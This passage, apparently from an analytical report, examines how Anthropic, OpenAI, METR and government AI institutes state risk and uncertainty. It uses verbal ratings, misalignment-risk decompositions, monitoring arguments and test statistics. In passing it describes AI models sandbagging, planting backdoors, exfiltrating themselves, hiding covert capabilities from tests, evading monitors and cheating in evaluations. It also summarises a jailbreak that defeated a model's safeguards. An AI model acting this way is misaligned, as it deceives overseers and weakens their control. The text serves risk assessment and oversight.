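Unlike the British and IPCC scales, Anthropic's ratings have no published key. Anthropic explained in the pilot report that the pathways to harm were not understood well enough for its authors to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". The February table and the April summary give the ratings without defining them. The August report has a section defining terms such as "coherent", "pervasive", "known", "severe" and "unmitigated", which Mowshowitz goes through one by one. All of the terms describe kinds of misalignment or harm, not levels of risk or likelihood.

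The August report also grades the claims in its argument with words such as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a chance of up to 10%. Few people would find that reassuring, so Anthropic presumably means much less. Anthropic rates safeguards as "somewhat likely" to have prevented the harm if such misalignment did exist. Mowshowitz remarked that this "is not that likely", but he, like other readers, had to guess what probability the phrase meant.

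Anthropic does attach a number to one phrase, "very large increase". It gives priority to forms of sabotage that could cause such an increase in the likelihood of later disasters, and a footnote in both the February and April reports gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. This is clearer than anything said about "low", but the figure is relative and the footnote gives no starting point. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 10% to 15%.

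Even with a key, a reader would need to know what the rating measures. According to Mowshowitz, the August argument treats risk as the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent, so the rating combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, one hypothetical threat might have a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing ten million people, and another a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 10,000. Both come to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so they deserve the same rating on this measure. A reader who thought the rating measured only likelihood would call the first low and the second high.

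The ratings are also ambiguous about whose risk they describe. In the February report, Anthropic undertook to assess both the additional risk from its own systems, given everyone else's, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These can differ greatly. If an attacker could get equally good help from a rival's model, Anthropic's model adds little risk, however dangerous such help may be. The summary table has one rating per threat and does not indicate which of the two risks is being rated.

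### The labels of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish short labels, but theirs classify what a model can do. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of several categories. In 2024, the GPT-4o system card rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The framework called these levels of "risk", which invited confusion because the definitions were mostly about capability. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical and called them capability thresholds. It also quantified the harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gave no probability of such harm once a model reached either level.

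Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are closer to a yes or no, since a model has either reached one or it hasn't.

OpenAI's labels can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology based on the model before safeguards, while Anthropic's "very low" rating for the risk from non-novel weapons described its models with safeguards in place, including models it had put under stronger protections because of the knowledge they might contain. The same model could correctly be rated High in the first sense and very low in the second.

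OpenAI's capability label doesn't depend on its filters, so it would have stayed correct even if they had been off for eleven months. Anthropic's risk rating did depend on its own filters, and it turned out to be wrong. But OpenAI's "High" label gives readers very little information about whether anyone is likely to get hurt, which a risk rating is at least meant to estimate.

### How readers understand such words

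People have long known that words of this kind mislead. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

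Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the likelihood terms that American intelligence agencies use, each with an official probability range. Without the ranges, participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66%. Making the ranges available in a separate window, or in a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, helped much less. So a key at the back of a 186-page risk report would probably not help readers much, but a range beside each rating might.

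Readers also tend to take probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported this tendency after testing the IPCC's terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers who interpret words like "very low" this way will think the risk is higher than the writer meant.

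The effect can be very large when the event is rare. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004), Knapp, Raynor and Berry told some heart patients that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect of a drug and told others that it affected 0.04% of users. The first group put the chance at 18% on average, and the second at about 2%. Both estimates were far too high, but the group given the word overestimated by much more.

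None of these experiments used the phrase "very low risk" about an AI model, and Anthropic's readers include specialists, who may interpret such phrases more accurately than heart patients do. But Kent's colleagues were also specialists, and they disagreed about a sentence they had written themselves. Many lay readers will probably take "very low" to mean a few per cent, even if Anthropic means something like one in 100,000. Some technical readers associate the phrase with the risk of nuclear accidents, so if Anthropic means one in 100, they will assume a far smaller number.

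### The case for words

Anthropic said it avoided giving a number because its authors could not agree on one, which is a serious reason. A figure such as 0.03% would have looked like a measurement, and people would have repeated it without the argument needed to interpret it. A rating such as "low" at least looks as imprecise as the knowledge it is based on. Ratings in words also let a group agree on a practical conclusion, such as that a model is safe enough to keep in service, when its members would never agree on a probability.

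The same vagueness is convenient for the developer. A rating of "very low" is hard to prove wrong, and if the developer later changes it to "low", readers can't tell how much more risk it is accepting. Psychologists have noticed that people mostly prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers, which Erev and Cohen (1990) called a "preference paradox".

Anthropic's argument is also stronger against a precise estimate than against a rough one. Suppose "very low" meant a chance of less than one in 1,000 per year. Colleagues who privately estimated one in 2,000 and one in 100,000 could both accept that description without settling their disagreement. A colleague who estimated one in 50 could not, and the company's decision-makers would be better off knowing that than having everyone agree on "very low".

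Deciding where to draw such lines would still be difficult. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance, and adjust. Nobody can do this for catastrophes that have never happened, so an AI developer's ranges would reflect only what its staff believed, not how often they had been right. The IPCC can offer more than that for many of its statements. Still, the ranges would have let readers see whether the increase Anthropic reported in April was larger or smaller than the one in August.

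## How does doubt about the evidence reach the final rating?

A developer's risk rating usually depends on many smaller judgements, each uncertain. How much of that uncertainty reaches the rating depends on how the developer combines the judgements and on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's August 2026 report is a good example because the company split the risk from misalignment into parts and graded a claim about almost every part.

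### The August argument

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. Under the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave). The definition covers computations that nobody can observe, but not honest mistakes.

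Risk is then the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. The main argument is about Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. The total has three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that emerges naturally and does harm through one of eight pathways that Anthropic lists. A model might weaken safety research by quietly holding back effort or by targeted interference. It might plant backdoors in code or poison training data to help later misaligned models. It might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Uncovered risk comes from the same kind of misalignment doing harm in any other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a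 person or another AI model created on purpose.

Anthropic then splits covered risk:

covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists in that form and to that degree. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions so narrow that it could plausibly go unnoticed in both. The two unknown parts include only severe misalignment, which is misalignment that could contribute to one of the pathways.

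Each of the three parts is a product:

part = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic uses five of the report's eight claims to grade these factors in words.

| Part of covered risk | P (probability) | H (harm) | U (share not prevented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
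| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with H (Claim 4) | Low when combined with P (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that engineered risk is low.

The argument about unknown pervasive misalignment relies more heavily on a single claim than the other arguments do. Almost all its reassurance comes from Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. No claim limits how much harm the misalignment could do, and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the harm.

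Claim 3 rests on four sub-claims, each weaker than Claim 3 itself. Anthropic judges severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and also given its alignment assessment, which tests how a model behaves. It judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, and also given the way it trained the models in question.

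Four modest judgements can support a strong one if they draw on different evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at a probability of 50%, and that four lines of evidence would each, alone, lower it to 20%, 20%, 40% and 40%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 3%. If they all reflect the same underlying observation, they lower it only to about 20%.

Anthropic's four lines of evidence overlap because they all depend on a misaligned model showing detectable signs. A clean record for earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and the same is true of a clean alignment assessment. The deliberately misaligned models were reassuring partly because their bad behaviour was easy to spot.

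### Multiplying uncertain factors

Another example with invented numbers helps show how doubt affects a product. If P, H and U are each 0.1, on a scale where a harm of 1 is the worst outcome considered, their product is 0.001.

Now suppose the developer knows only that each of the three factors is between 0.03 and 0.3, a tenfold range that a word like "low" could easily cover. Their product could then be anywhere from about 0.00003 to about 0.03, a thousandfold range.

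The ends of that range are unlikely if the factors are independent, because all three factors would have to be at their lowest, or all at their highest. If each factor is also spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, the product falls between about 0.0001 and 0.008 in 95% of cases, which is still a range of almost 90 to one.

The average matters more than the range here, because Anthropic defines risk as expected harm. In this example the product's median is 0.00085, but its average is 0.0016, because a few high values raise an average more than a few low ones reduce it. A developer who multiplies median estimates of the three factors will therefore underestimate the risk, even if each estimate is reasonable. If the factors rise and fall together, the average increases to 0.0039, even though each factor's range is unchanged.

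### When one assumption supports several claims

Factors rise and fall together when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose P, H and U are each 0.1 as long as some assumption holds, but each is 0.5 if it fails, and that the chance of its failing is 10%. The risk is then

0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0009 + 0.0125 ≈ 0.013

This total is about 13 times the original figure, and 93% of it comes from the 10% chance that the assumption is false. More evidence about the case where the assumption holds would hardly help. If the developer showed that the product in that case was ten times smaller, the total would fall only from 0.0134 to 0.0126. Reducing the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would lower the total to about 0.002.

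In the August report, Claim 1 comes closest to being such an assumption. It concerns covert capabilities, which a model would need to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate it and limit its harm. Anthropic's evidence is that in tests its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing carefully when to act. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

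Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though he is sceptical of some of the evidence. Models with strong covert capabilities could recognise the tests for those capabilities and produce the same weak results that Anthropic found. The calculation above still applies if the claim is only probably true. Anthropic calls it "unlikely" that the claim is wrong, a word British intelligence analysts use for a probability of about 25% to 35%. If the claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, the invented risk figure rises to about 0.038.

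The result also depends on the 0.5, which may be too high. A model that could deceive its overseers might not try to, and it may lack other abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. If each factor rises only to 0.2 when the assumption fails, the total is 0.0017, less than twice the original. The dispute is therefore about both how likely Claim 1 is to be false and what would still protect people if it were.

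Claim 6 bears on that, and Mowshowitz rejects it. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists without Anthropic's knowledge, it has already escaped detection, so the company is unlikely to have mitigated the harm. His objection concerns how the factors combine, because U has to be the share of harm that gets past the safeguards when the misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it. Safeguards that work well against known problems may do much worse in that case.

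The same difficulty affects part of Anthropic's case for Claim 5. Anthropic argues that a model that set out to do harm would probably have to try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and then act. If monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 100 attempts is over 99%. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitors cannot recognise this kind of behaviour at all, the chance of catching any attempt can't exceed 90%, however many the model makes.

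Mowshowitz gives a real example of many warnings going unnoticed. In the misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations behind the higher August rating, models had access to the open internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review after events at OpenAI. The example shows that many chances to detect a problem help little if they share a blind spot. It does not refute Claim 5, because monitoring may be weaker for evaluations than for ordinary internal use.

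Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument, and each threatens more than one claim:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

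Mowshowitz complains that at several points Anthropic concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. This is mostly fair for the individual claims, but the final rating did change, from the "very low" that the claims implied to "low".

Raising the rating by one step at the end doesn't require reliable figures for P, H and U, which nobody has, and it can allow for a shared error that a claim-by-claim review would miss. But the increase is one step whether Anthropic thinks Claim 1 has a 1% or a 20% chance of being false. A reader also can't tell which of the four limitations would have to be resolved before the rating could go back down.

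### The risks outside the covered part

Most of the August argument is about covered risk, but the total also includes the other two parts, so it can't be smaller than the largest of the three. Anthropic calls engineered risk "low". If "low" means more than "very low", the total must be at least "low" even with perfect confidence in every claim about covered risk, as Mowshowitz noticed. Anthropic says it moved the total up a step because of uncertainty, but that explanation is unnecessary if it uses the words consistently, and the claims can't be added up if it doesn't.

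Suppose covered risk is 0.001 and engineered risk is 0.01. Leaving uncovered risk aside, the total is 0.011. Dividing covered risk by ten reduces the total only to 0.0101, so further work on the part of the argument about covered risk, which is the most detailed, would make almost no difference. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues only briefly that a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection and that few people would be motivated to try.

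Risk from pathways Anthropic didn't list is even harder to bound. Its case for Claim 7 is essentially that it thought carefully about how misalignment might cause harm and came up with eight pathways. Mowshowitz objects with a comparison from machine learning, where developers judge a model on examples they kept out of its training. If Anthropic had built its defences without thinking of these eight pathways and then found that they stopped all eight, that would be some evidence about how they would handle a ninth. But Anthropic built them with the eight in mind, so their success against the list is weak evidence about any pathway missing from it.

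The definitions narrow the problem further, since Anthropic's threat model concerns harm that a model intends. Mowshowitz points to failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He describes most of what happened there as incidental harm, including damage to a training pipeline, with no plan to sabotage safety research. Such harm could be serious yet fall partly outside the sum. A developer can reasonably assess it elsewhere, as long as readers do not take the misalignment rating to include it.

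### METR's reviews

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments five times, with varying access. Its reviews are the best outside evidence of whether the ratings follow from the reasoning. METR repeatedly accepted a reassuring conclusion while objecting to the argument for it.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed that the risk was low. METR disagreed mainly about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which might influence a model's actions without Anthropic detecting it. Anthropic's later Claim 1 addresses much the same weakness.

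In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found problems with the strength of the reasoning. The main dispute was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to reveal existing misalignment given that the model could often recognise tests. Sensitivity affects how much a clean result should reduce concern. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that probability to about 1% if the assessment would catch nine in ten misaligned models, but only to about 7% if it would catch three in ten.

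METR reviewed the version of 11 February. Anthropic then provided a revised document dated 3 March, and METR published a second review to cover the changes. METR expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report.

#### The May 2026 review

METR's review in May is the clearest example of a reviewer agreeing with a rating but finding the reported evidence inadequate to establish it. METR was reviewing the section of the February report where Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain.

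Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get answers to such surveys that match what people can really do with a model's help.

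Anthropic had also counted one missing survey response as negative. If this was the survey of 16 employees in the Opus 4.6 card, the statistical effect was small, because dropping one answer only raises the upper bound on the share of staff who might hold the positive view from about 17% to about 18%. But counting a missing response as a "no" made the agreement look more complete than it was. With so few respondents, readers also have to rely on the developer to report each response correctly.

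METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had considered whether models could fully automate research and development, but a model could substantially speed up AI research long before that, and the speed-up might itself contribute to a catastrophe. Even a perfect survey about full automation would have missed this. METR recommended better framing, a larger sample and more detailed response options for the survey, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

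METR added that, from the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. More evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model was automating research in any key domain. The rating turned out to be well founded, but readers in February had little way of knowing that.

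Anthropic responded with planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic could easily correct a miscounted answer, but it could not enlarge a finished survey or fill the gap about partial automation by editing the text.

#### The October 2026 review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether that evidence was complete or correct. They would also have missed any monitoring failure that Anthropic did not know about.

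Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback and kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

#### The November 2026 reviews

METR had much better access for its next review, because Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

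Cotra (2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research.

In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the text Anthropic showed METR was less definite. In that text, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly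 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public report did not convey the doubt in the private one. With any realistic margin of error, a best estimate of 1.97 leaves a substantial chance that the true value is above 2, perhaps almost one in two if the errors are symmetrical. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described the best estimate, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that the threshold might already have been crossed.

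METR published its broader findings the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9. Its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

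The baseline also matters because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. METR attributed about 80% of the increase by October to AI, a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, found the evidence stronger than METR did and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

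METR and Anthropic could agree that the risk was low but disagree about the threshold, because the threshold was an early warning meant to come before serious danger. The agreed rating therefore does not show the disagreement, which matters more than the rating to anyone who wants to know how soon the risk might rise.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR reports finding most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its most important conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement.

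Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

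### Stating confidence in a safety case

Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have faced similar problems. They write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Users of Assurance 2.0, the method mentioned earlier, divide the main claim into smaller ones, support the lowest claims with evidence, and record "defeaters", which are reasons a step in the argument might fail.

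In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They wanted to give a level of confidence in the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk, instead of a yes or no.

Applying the method to the August report would require Anthropic to state how confident it was in each claim and how those confidence levels combine. Small doubts about individual claims can add up. Suppose an argument needs all eight of its claims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being false. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 34%. If nothing is known about how the claims are related, that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. To guarantee that it stays below 5% however the claims are related, each claim could have at most about a 0.6% chance of being false.

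Dependence has the opposite effect here from the one in the earlier example. When claims tend to fail together, at least one failure is less likely, but a failure removes several protections at once. Confidence in the argument also differs from the probability of catastrophe, because a model may do no harm even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Anthropic would have to report both to clear up the ambiguity in "low".

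Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but trying to do so improved the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they introduced a version of the Delphi method carried out entirely by language models. In the usual version, human experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasons and revise. The exercise is easier to repeat with models, but models with similar training may agree closely because they share the same mistakes.

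They also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and ways to present confidence to the executives who make the decisions. These proposals are useful even without precise probabilities. For the August report, the most urgent defeater would probably be that models with strong covert capabilities had concealed them in the tests, because many other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Anthropic already lists that possibility as a limitation. Next to the rating, it could state how likely it thinks the possibility is, which claims would still hold if it were true, and what result would change its mind.

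## How do government institutes state what they are sure of?

The British and American institutes mostly report what a model did in a test and leave others to judge how dangerous it is. They are fairly open about sampling error and the limits of their testing, but seldom estimate how likely or how severe a harm might be. Both used the initials AISI in 2024. The British institute kept the initials when it changed its name in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

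### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, alongside its *Fourth progress report* (2024). According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the institute called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers could not connect the results to known products. That November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a much fuller report on a named model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release in October.

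The institutes told readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They said the findings were preliminary, and that judging the size and probability of the risks would require other factors they had not covered. They had access for only a limited period, so they expected that users would probably find better ways to use the model and to get around its safeguards.

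The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The American institute gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Sonnet solved 32.5% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and had experts grade their difficulty. Sonnet solved five (36%) of the 14 tasks graded at apprentice level, meaning one to three years' professional experience, and its predecessor solved four (29%), a difference of one task.

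In biology, the American institute compared the models with human experts on multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It did about as well as they did on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The institute wrote that such questions give only a preliminary indication, and that laboratory trials with people would be a better guide to real-world effects.

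The institutes drew error bars of one standard error on either side of each score. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who takes them for 95% intervals will think the scores are about twice as precise as they are. In their report on OpenAI's o1 that December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) added that the bars did not account for how much the results might change with a different agent design, or scaffold.

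A comparison of the two reports suggests that this mattered. Sonnet's average success rate per attempt on the same 40 public challenges rose from 26.5% in November to 29.8% in December. The standard errors of about seven points mainly reflect the choice of challenges, which was the same both times, so they can't explain the change. A rough calculation from the task-by-task results suggests that chance differences between attempts would typically account for only about one point. A likelier cause is that the institutes had adapted their agents for o1 between the two reports.

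On those challenges, o1 solved 45.0%, with a standard error of 8.0 points, and Sonnet solved 35.0%, with a standard error of 7.6. The 95% intervals, roughly 29% to 61% and 20% to 50%, overlap heavily. A task-by-task comparison, which is more informative, shows that o1 solved every challenge that Sonnet did and four more. If the models were equally good, the same model would come out ahead on all four about one time in eight, so this is some evidence that o1 is better, but it is weak.

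The December report also appears to contain a reporting error, which error bars would not reveal. Its summary gives o1 a score of 46% on apprentice-level tasks, the same as Sonnet, but its results section gives o1 36%. A score of 36% is not possible on the 13 tasks in this group. The figure may be o1's score on one type of apprentice-level task, which was also 36%. With so few tasks, a score of 46% has a 95% interval from about 19% to 73%, so the error hardly affects what readers can conclude about o1.

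The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the institutes made no claims about other versions. The British institute wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of the model's abilities.

The institutes were firmer about safeguards. An attack that the British institute had developed against the previous Sonnet got the new one to comply with 77.8% of harmful requests in one test set on a single attempt, and with 97.8% within five attempts. The British institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting answers to malicious questions. One working attack was enough to establish this weakness, but the institute could not have shown that the safeguards were sound, however many attacks had failed.

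### Trends, rankings and time lags

The institutes have since published more about trends and comparisons between models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives an average success rate of 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The summary gives no interval for either figure. The UK government (2025) noted that the results came from controlled tests, not real-world use. But UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the findings as an authoritative picture of what the systems "can and cannot currently do". The claim about what they cannot do is hard to justify, because test scores are only lower bounds on ability.

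CAISI has concentrated on Chinese models. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from a user's task. Readers can't tell from this ratio alone how often the models followed such instructions.

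For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks into one capability score, using a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75% of the time if it scored 200 points higher.

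| Model | Capability score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

The 51-point gap between the last two models means odds about 1.3 times as high. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 105 points, so CAISI had good reason to call them similar. CAISI also disclosed that it had tested V4 on only part of one cyber benchmark and used the statistical method to estimate the full score.

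CAISI's headline estimate, that DeepSeek V4 lagged "about 8 months" behind the best American models, had no uncertainty interval. The estimate depends considerably on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked similar to models only about two months old. CAISI had chosen its own benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes selective reporting less likely. UK AISI estimated that V4 and another recent open model were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks alone. A range is more informative than a single number, but in a one-line summary it could describe either the spread between tests or the statistical error.

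CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned readers that they could not directly compare these scores with those in its first DeepSeek report, because it had since enlarged the set of questions.

UK AISI and CAISI worked together again on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports that K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 tasks, each about exploiting a flaw in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The institutes explained that K3's overall cyber score had a wider interval than other models'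 scores because that score was based on this benchmark alone.

They also gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. That success shows that the model can complete the attack, but it is a poor measure of reliability because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

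Test results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. In posts about its 2026 work, UK AISI reported that raising the usual computing limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. It also found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, at least two of which they thought were probably saturated. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said the purpose was to learn how to test together, not to produce new results.

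### Sharing information between tests

The institutes often have to draw conclusions from few results, because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars, according to UK AISI's post *HiBayES*. The accompanying paper, also titled *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), recommends hierarchical Bayesian models for this situation. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated prior, a range of values that the analyst considers plausible, and updates it with the test results. In a hierarchical analysis, tasks belong to groups, and the estimate for each group also uses results from the others, a method called partial pooling.

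A simple version gives a weighted average:

pooled estimate = (n × own pass rate + k × average of related groups) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of tasks in the group and k is how many tasks' worth of evidence the other groups provide. k is large when the groups have similar pass rates and small when their pass rates vary widely. A full hierarchical model estimates this similarity from the data.

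Suppose a model passes nine of ten tasks that test one dangerous skill, but averages 50% on related skills. The numbers are invented.

| Result | k | Pooled estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2 | 83% | 59–98% |
| 9 of 10 | 20 | 63% | 46–79% |
| 90 of 100 | 20 | 83% | 76–89% |

With k at 20, the calculation is (9 + 10)/30, or 63%. Pooling lowers the estimate by 20 points compared with k at 2 and narrows the interval. If a developer's threshold were 80%, the model would be above it with k at 2 and below it with k at 20. With 100 tasks, the estimate depends mostly on the model's own results.

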